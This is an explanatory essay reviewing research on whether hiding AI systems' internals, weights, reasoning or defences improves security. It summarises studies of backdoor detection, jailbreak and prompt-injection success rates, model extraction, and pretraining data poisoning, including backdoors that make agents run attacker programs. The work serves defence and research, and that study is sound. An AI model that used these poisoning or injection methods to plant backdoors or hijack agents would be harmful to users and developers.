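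In May 2025, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether or not they use interpretability. Nanda thought people had held black-box methods to a strict standard while assuming that interpretability would meet it, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Introducing a later 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda was enthusiastic about probes, calling them simple, boring and effective.

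The main difficulty Nanda raised is proving that a model has no mechanism for deception. One reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. Others doubted this was practical. One said that existing explanations captured perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered, and another said that a lot could hide in the fine details of an explanation that looked nearly complete. A more hopeful reader thought it would be enough to know whether deception was rising or falling from one model to the next, which requires much less than proving there is none.

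Amodei is more optimistic than Nanda about what looking inside models could eventually do, but their positions are compatible, because a tool can find many weaknesses without being able to show that none are left. A study by Qin, Hua and colleagues, including Nanda, illustrates how far tools are from finding even that many. It assumed that the defender already knows what a backdoor does and tried to work out its trigger from the model's internals. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Since then, progress in reading neurons has given auditors more to work with.

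### Planted and natural weaknesses

In most of these experiments, researchers take a finished model and briefly train it further on one peculiar behaviour. This extra training may leave unusually clear traces, while weaknesses that arise by accident during ordinary training may be spread more thinly through the weights.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a weakness affects how easily it can be found. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internals. Their success varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's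 original training, which is closer to how a natural weakness would arise. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them from another model's answers.

Planted behaviours can also be weaker than researchers assume. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench's smaller set. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. A new detection method worked on all seven, which is encouraging, but tests should not penalise investigators for missing a behaviour that hardly ever appears.

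*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards. The model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its other abilities, and produce text and internal activity that look natural on ordinary prompts. In the paper's comparison of earlier work, the only property listed as reported for Anthropic's 2025 game is how often the target behaviour appeared.

Natural weaknesses could also be easier to find than planted ones, because many probably show up on a wide range of inputs and models usually haven't been trained to conceal them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Researchers can try the tools on models with nothing planted in them, but then they have no known answers to check the results against.

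## Experiments that vary how much the attacker knows

Experiments with planted weaknesses measure what defenders can find. Researchers test whether secrecy stops attackers by varying how much they know about a system when they attack it and counting how often they succeed. Secrecy usually makes attacks harder, though in some of these experiments the difference is surprisingly small.

### What an attacker can know

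*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access from two levels of black-box access. An attacker with black-box access may see the scores the model gives to possible outputs, such as the probability of each next word, or only the finished text.

Some attackers can't test their inputs on the target before the real attack. They can still try a *transfer attack*, in which they practise on a *surrogate*, a model they do have access to, and hope that the inputs that work on it also work on the target. For example, a spammer might look for messages that get past a public spam filter and then send them to a company whose filter is secret.

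Attackers also differ in what they know about the defences. Researchers often test a defence against an "adaptive" attacker, but according to *PIPETTE* (2026) the term has two meanings. In machine learning, it usually means someone who knows how the defence works. In computer security, it usually means someone who keeps improving an attack by trying it on the target. Hiding a defence's design hinders the first kind of attacker, but the second kind may not need to know the design.

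### Inside knowledge and repeated tries

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for groups of AI models that work together on medical cases. The attacks were *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Three attacks that the researchers wrote using their knowledge of how the defence worked succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An AI attacker that had no information about the defence, but could rewrite its text in response to each answer, succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

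The comparison is not quite fair, because the second attacker was stronger to begin with. With no defence in place, it succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% for the other attacks. Still, keeping the defence secret did not stop this attacker.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a chatbot protected by filters. A ready-made attack succeeded 0% of the time, one prepared on a substitute system succeeded 33% of the time, and one refined with feedback from the target succeeded 71% of the time.

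Some defences depend on secrecy by design. One that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions both times, they probably come from instructions hidden in the material it was given, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew nothing about this succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy made attacks fail almost five times as often, but most still succeeded.

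Developers may therefore gain more from limiting how often an attacker can try than from hiding how a defence works. Such limits are hard to enforce against someone who can open many accounts.

### Does it help to have the weights?

In principle, having a model's weights can't hurt an attacker, who can always ignore them and use a black-box attack. But the known attacks that use the weights are not always better than those that don't.

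Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested jailbreaks on five small open-weight models. On average, 16 black-box attacks succeeded 37% of the time, and four attacks that need the weights succeeded about 42% of the time. On one model, Qwen3-8B, the attacks that use the weights did worse, succeeding 31% of the time compared with 44% for the black-box attacks. The two groups contain different attacks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

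Knowing the weights probably helps an attacker less with language models than with image models because text comes in whole words. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't change a word very slightly, so calculating which small changes would help is a poor guide. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. On a selection of test scenarios, human contestants in a public competition collectively beat the defences every time, with only limited information about the systems they were attacking, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

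These comparisons leave out retraining, which may be the main advantage of having the weights. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

Hong and colleagues also compared the five open-weight models with six they reached only through companies' servers. The same 16 black-box attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the hosted models and 36.8% of the time on the open-weight models. This difference doesn't show that keeping weights secret protects a model, because the attacks didn't use any model's weights and one of the hosted models, DeepSeek-V3, has public weights.

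Even before any attack, the open-weight models complied with 36% of the harmful requests, compared with 10% for the hosted models. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones at nearly the same rate in both groups, 21.2% for the open-weight models and 20.4% for the hosted ones. Some of the small models also failed to understand the rewritten requests, which made them look more secure than they were.

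### Attacks prepared on another model

A transfer attack works if the surrogate and the target share a weakness. They often do, probably because developers train their models in similar ways on similar data.

*JailBound* (2026) reports how often jailbreaks prepared on one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, worked on other companies' models without further adjustment. The success rate was 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all have secret weights, and 41% and 44% on two small open-weight models. The models with secret weights resisted better, but they are also larger and had different safety training, so secrecy may not be the reason.

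Attackers may not need to know which model they are attacking. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) altered computer programs so that GPT-4o would misjudge what the code does. The same programs consistently misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes attacks on systems that look for suspicious internet traffic. When the surrogate consisted of decision trees and the target was a conventional neural network, transfer attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time on most datasets. Two of the three attack methods did much better against language models that do the same job, averaging between 29% and 69% success depending on the dataset. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large public competition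 in which prompt injections did not transfer easily between open-source models and the most advanced ones.

Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a system better if the attacker can't download anything similar. If a company makes only small changes to a popular open-weight model, keeping the new weights secret probably doesn't hide much from an attacker.

### What it costs to reveal that a defence exists

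*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much it helps a defender to hide one small fact: whether their image classifier is an ordinary one or a "defended" one, built to withstand adversarial examples. The attacker can't query this classifier, so they slightly alter pictures until a surrogate model gets them wrong, then send those pictures to the target. The attacker must choose whether to use an ordinary surrogate or a defended one.

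The researchers ran nine attacks using 181 models, of which 18 were surrogates and 163 were targets. On average, attackers did best when their surrogate was of the same kind as the target. For example, these are the percentages of pictures that the targets got wrong under an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
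| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

(Much of this is ordinary error. With no attack at all, the undefended targets got 24% of the pictures wrong and the defended ones 28%.)

Suppose the defender announces whether their model is defended. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same kind, and gets 58.16 if the model is undefended and 36.41 if it is defended. The defender therefore prefers to announce a defended model.

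A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability that they use an undefended model. The attacker's expected result is

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q$$

with an undefended surrogate, and

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

with a defended one. The first expression rises with $q$ and the second falls. The attacker will go for whichever is larger, so the defender does best where the two are equal:

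$$q = \frac{36.41 - 30.01}{28.15 + 1.57} = \frac{6.40}{29.72} \approx 0.215$$

The defender should use an undefended model about 21.5% of the time. The attacker then gets 36.07% with either surrogate, compared with 36.41% when the choice is public, so secrecy lowers the attacker's result by about a third of a percentage point.

Fenaux and colleagues made the same calculation for all nine attacks on two collections of pictures, giving 18 cases. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of them and made no difference in the other seven. The largest loss was 1.04 percentage points. When they let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, disclosure lowered the defender's result by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the other collection. The calculation could not have shown a benefit from disclosure, because they assumed that a defender who discloses must commit to one kind of model.

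The secret adds so little protection because an attacker can guess it. A defended model is usually the better choice, so even an attacker with no information should use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time in the ImageNet example. A wrong guess would make the attack much weaker. On the other collection, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the defended models' error rate by 4.6 points, compared with 17.2 points for the best attack with a defended surrogate.

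The defender in the example could publish the 21.5% figure and lose nothing, as long as nobody knew which model was in use. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the outcome of the random choice works like a key and everything else can be public.

The defender in these games reveals only that a defence exists, not which defence it is, how it works or what the weights are. Fenaux and colleagues take the result as a sign of a more general conflict between transparency and security. They may be right, but the 1.04 points don't measure how much publishing any of those details would reduce security.

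### Defences that hid the attacker's signal

Some defences hide useful information even from an attacker who has all the weights. To alter a picture, a white-box attacker usually calculates the *gradient*, the list of slopes showing how the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of ten before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so almost every slope is zero and the gradient doesn't show which changes would fool the model. But a slightly larger change can still fool it.

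In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences presented at a leading conference that year as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, the usual tool for finding a model's weaknesses. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using methods that included approximating the hidden gradient. The defences had disabled the usual tool but left the models about as weak as before.

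Later tests of language models found a similar false sense of security for a different reason. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied had originally reported attack success rates near zero, often because their developers had tested them on a fixed list of old attacks. They designed new attacks for each defence, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. A detector called PIGuard did somewhat better than the others, but 71% of attacks still got past it.

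A defence can be useful without hiding anything. In image recognition, developers can make models more robust by generating strong attacks throughout training and teaching the model to withstand them. According to Nasr and colleagues, no other kind of training against attacks has given meaningful protection, and this kind has protected models only against the types of attack used in the training.

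### What explanations and queries reveal

Explanations make a system less opaque to its users, but attackers can read them too. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a secret formula that multiplies each of 100 facts about them by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who sees only the scores needs about 100 queries to work out the weights. If the lender also tells applicants how much a one-unit change in each fact would change their score, a single explanation reveals every weight.

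Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that an outsider can reconstruct a simple neural network from gradient-based explanations. In experiments, their attacks needed far fewer queries than attacks that used only the model's predictions. In 2021, Reza Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This could be a serious breach of privacy if, for instance, everyone in the data had the same disease.

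An attacker without a suitable surrogate can sometimes make one from the target model's ordinary answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers showed in 2016 that they could closely copy simple models with a moderate number of queries. A year later, others trained a surrogate for a hidden image classifier on its answers and used the surrogate to prepare transfer attacks.

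*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying how a model behaves from recovering its internal parts. Large language models are hard to copy in full. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of such attacks, cites a finding that imitations mostly pick up a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. It also describes a tool that can tell which of 42 language models an application uses, with over 95% accuracy, after only eight exchanges. Identifying the model could be more useful to an attacker than imitating it, because the attacker can then practise on the same model elsewhere.

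Outsiders can recover some internal parts because of how language models produce words. In its last step, a model has a list of $d$ numbers, $h$, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, $W$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The list $z$ may contain 100,000 scores, but it is always a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$. If $d$ were 3, someone who collected enough lists of scores would notice that they were all mixtures of the same three lists. The same reasoning applies to real models, where $d$ is often in the thousands. In 2024, two teams used it to work out $d$ for language models they could reach only through queries, and one of them also recovered $W$, except for an unknown rotation.

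Companies then restricted the score information available to customers. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's architectural properties could still be inferred. Their method uses only the probability of each token the model produces and the model's response time. On 32 open-source models, where they could check the answers, their estimates of $d$ were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and weights were off by about 53%.

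The restrictions did not stop the leak, but they made it much more expensive to exploit. Ellis and colleagues needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as one of the 2024 attacks, typically about 400 billion for each model. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. Few attackers would pay this for a rough estimate of a model's size, which is little help in breaking into anything.

### Hidden reasoning and stronger attackers

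Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a kind of explanation, and developers can hide it from users. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested how much hiding the reasoning protects Google's Gemini models against prompt injection.

In each of 100 scenarios, 16 attacking AI agents tried to make a target AI agent do something unrelated to its task. For example, a user asks the target to book a tutoring session, and a hidden instruction gets it to record someone's blood pressure instead. The attackers shared notes and looked at one another's best attempts. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target withstood 150 attempts.

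| Target | Reasoning visible, weaker attacker | Reasoning hidden, weaker attacker | Reasoning hidden, stronger attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92 | 100 | 87 |

The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the stronger one on Gemini 4 Argon. Hiding the reasoning improved resistance by 2 to 12 percentage points, and the improvements of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Switching to the stronger attacker reduced resistance by 8 to 39 points. When Kurakin and colleagues let the stronger attacker make up to 320 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell further, to 66%.

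Google's deployed systems should do better than this because the researchers switched off the defences outside the models. The injected instructions were also harmless, so they contained fewer signs of an attack for a model to detect.

Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood the full attack in only 1% of scenarios. The attackers never used the public weights. They reached these models through hosted services, as they would have reached a model with secret weights, so the public weights don't explain the result.

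The experiments measure different things, so it is hard to give a single figure for how much secrecy helps. Secrecy seems to help most when it deprives attackers of feedback, and least when they can guess the secret or find a similar model to practise on.

The benefit may not last, because attackers learn. In another of Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the stronger attacker started without any known strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 35% of scenarios when the attacker could not save what it learned from one scenario to the next, but in 5% when it could save the strategies that had worked. Attackers can also share what they learn. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but once attackers know a model's weaknesses, the company has to retrain the model or find a way to block each attack.

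## Experiments on whether larger models are weaker

People who worry about hidden weaknesses in AI usually have the largest models in mind. A model with more weights, or *parameters*, gives people more to read and may contain more weaknesses, just as programmers expect more bugs in a longer program. Researchers can test whether attacks work better on larger models, but these tests don't compare readable systems with unreadable ones, because nobody can fully read a small language model either. So far, larger models look easier to poison during training in most studies, but often harder to fool once they are trained.

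### Two hundred and fifty documents

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of this text. Under that assumption, size would give some protection, because larger models train on more text and an attacker would need to write more to reach the same percentage.

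*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant one simple backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

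The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and by the end of training the rise was over 200.

The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. So their share of the training data was

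$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 600 \text{ million}} = 0.0035\%$$

for the smallest model and

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 13 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

for the largest. The poison was about 22 times more dilute in the largest model and still worked. If the share had been what mattered, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest.

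Dilution probably matters less than people expected because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to teach the model not to respond to the trigger with gibberish. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data separately from model size by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

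A model that produces gibberish is much less harmful than one that steals data. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by the standards of 2026.

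An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which is harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that trying to post a comment on a random web page would put poison into the final training data about 0.13% of the time. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts, which is well within the reach of automated posting.

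### Poison that does real damage

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous behaviour. Their models became agents that type commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them download and run a program of the attacker's choice. After clean post-training, the researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one try produced the malicious command.

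| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string planted by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of data cannot explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

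However, this attack used 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1% of the training data, which is about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent produced the command on just 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. These results therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

Graf and colleagues got a different result after post-training. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After post-training on clean data, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

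The two studies may disagree because one planted a preference between companies and the other planted a backdoor. A preference affects many ordinary answers, so post-training has more chances to change it than to change a backdoor. The ranges of model sizes also overlap only slightly. Neither study shows what would happen in a commercial model, which is far larger than any model they tested.

One of Graf and colleagues' results fits the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the data, the shift before post-training grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, so it saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

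Studies of *fine-tuning*, a little further training of a finished model, mostly find that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster on average, but Google's Gemma-2 models probably showed the opposite trend. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how much random poison, without a backdoor, harms a model's ordinary predictions. As the share of poison in the training data grew, the harm rose more steeply in larger models.

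Even if a model's size made no difference to how it learns, a larger model would be harder to defend, because the defender has to find the same 250 poisoned documents in 22 times as much text. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents does not solve the problem, because an attacker can plant 2,500 and expect 250 to pass.

### Attacks on finished models

An attacker who cannot change the training data has to fool the trained model. Researchers ideally test whether size helps a model resist such attacks by comparing models that differ in little except size.

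Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came close to this with Pythia, a family of open models all trained the same way. They turned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, then used the weights to search for a few nonsense tokens that would flip each answer when added to the end of a text.

The effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the models judged which of two words was longer.

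Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same level of resistance. They also resisted the attack better when the nonsense came slightly earlier in the text, although no model reliably resisted it when the nonsense came at the beginning.

The researchers also compared what attack and defence cost. Let $D$ be the computation the defender spends on this training, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For the spam task, the results roughly followed

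$$A = kD^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to spend only about 1.4 times as much. So for a model of any given size, the attacker gains an advantage when both sides double their spending. But $k$ was higher for larger models. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

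The benefit of size is clearer in image models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. However, the average includes random noise and ordinary image corruption, so it may be a poor guide to how well larger models resist an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

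Comparisons of chatbots give less consistent results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and jailbreak success, so attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. In the same paper, 30.8% of attacks succeeded against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. In three model families that *JailBound* tested, a middle size was the most vulnerable. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that some attacks worked better on larger models, though less so on GPT models, which had stronger safety training.

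How well a model resists attack also depends on how capable the attacker is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of AI attackers and AI targets. Attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. A larger model may therefore be safer from today's attackers but lose that advantage when attackers use more capable models. In Google's tests of its Gemini models, a stronger attacker also succeeded much more often.

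### Public competitions and the models of 2026

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so studies of commercial systems often use capability as a rough substitute. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that all 22 models failed repeatedly, and that size and capability had little to do with how often they failed. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

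A later competition focused on prompt injections that leave no sign in the agent's final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but the correlation (−0.31) would account for only about 10% of the differences between models and could easily be chance.

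Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, and attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

Results for newer models look similar. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it was 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two. Capability seems to help within a family, but even Claude Sonnet 5, the least robust of these Claude models, did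 much better than Sol. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same test.

Training on known attacks may explain part of this. According to The Decoder, the test comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which also ran both competitions. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the companies whose models they worked on, and those companies can use the attacks in training.

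### Size, defences and permissions

Larger commercial models tend to be newer, and their developers have usually trained them harder against known attacks. If such a model resists attacks better, the extra parameters may have contributed little. Newer models are not always more robust. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's own test of resistance to prompt injection, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking.

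Developers also give their most capable models more to do, which can change the results even when the weights stay the same. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Someone who compared a small model in the coding environment with a large one operating a computer might blame size for a difference caused by the setting.

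A model can also be harder to attack and still be the bigger risk, because a successful attack does more damage. Suppose a small model sorts a company's email, and attacks on it succeed 20% of the time and cost $50 each. A large model pays the company's invoices, and attacks on it succeed only 2% of the time but cost $10,000. The expected loss per attempt is

$$0.20 \times \$50 = \$10$$

for the small model and

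$$0.02 \times \$10{,}000 = \$200$$

for the large one. The large model is ten times harder to attack, yet each attempt costs the company 20 times as much on average. If the company capped the loss from any attack at $100, the expected loss from the large model would fall to $2.

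## What decades of open and closed software show

For decades, programmers have published the source code of some programs and kept that of others secret, so conventional software has a much longer record than AI models on whether secrecy improves security. The record is less useful for judging the effects of unreadability, because engineers can usually understand source code once they can see it.

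### What Kerckhoffs's principle forbids

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it, as long as the key is secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the idea as "the enemy knows the system being used."

An enemy can capture equipment or bribe a clerk, so the design of a widely used cipher will probably leak eventually. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relied on keeping the design secret, it needs a new cipher after a leak.

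The principle does not forbid secrecy as an extra layer of protection. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) concedes that hiding how a system works may make attacks harder if the system already has the best protections available. This fits the experiments on AI defences, where secrecy usually helped a little. Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy. A company that does so may feel safer than it is, and they think decades of experience show that opacity also tends to make designs worse.

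### When openness helps both sides equally

Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a 2002 paper by the security engineer Ross Anderson, showed that under fairly standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

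In the model, testers find the obvious bugs first. After 10,000 hours of testing and fixing, most remaining bugs take longer than 10,000 hours to find, so an attacker who starts looking will need roughly another 10,000 hours to find one.

Now suppose the same program had been closed from the start, and that every bug takes five times as long to find without the source code. The defenders' 10,000 hours then achieve only as much as 2,000 hours would have with the source. An attacker with the source would then need about 2,000 hours to find a bug. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works at a fifth of the speed, which brings the time back to about 10,000 hours.

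The cancellation is exact if bugs vary enough in difficulty. Say that a bug causes a failure $\varepsilon$ times per hour of testing on average, so it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. In Anderson's model, the number of bugs with rates near $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, which means there are about as many one-in-1,000-hour bugs as one-in-10,000-hour bugs. With $k$ as the constant of proportion, the failure rate after $t$ hours is

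$$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{k}{t}$$

The same assumptions give the number of bugs that attackers find in $s$ hours and that defenders have missed in $t$ hours:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon s})\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = k \ln\!\left(1+\frac{s}{t}\right)$$

Only the ratio $s/t$ matters. If closing the source makes both sides five times slower, the ratio stays the same. (With 100 equally difficult weaknesses, by contrast, slowing both sides could help either of them.)

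A company that keeps its code secret can still read it, which should give it an advantage over attackers. Anderson answered that a large commercial product might have dozens of inside testers but tens of thousands of outside ones, who work without the source code and soon do most of the effective testing. That seems right for an operating system in 2002, but a company that did nearly all its own testing would keep the advantage.

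### What upsets the balance

Anderson never claimed that open and closed programs are equally secure in practice. In a fuller version of the argument from 2005, Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions. There must be many bugs, they must be independent of one another, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one immediately. Real software departs from this in several ways:

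- **Slow repairs.** IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Many customers also delay installing fixes, for fear of breaking something.
- **Embarrassed vendors.** Some companies keep quiet about a flaw until publicity forces them to act. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.
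- **Few readers.** Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. They are unlikely to study the smartcard drivers in Linux as hard as a hostile government might.
- **New kinds of attack.** When a researcher publishes a new technique, an attacker can quickly search open code for places where it works. Doing the same to a closed program takes longer.
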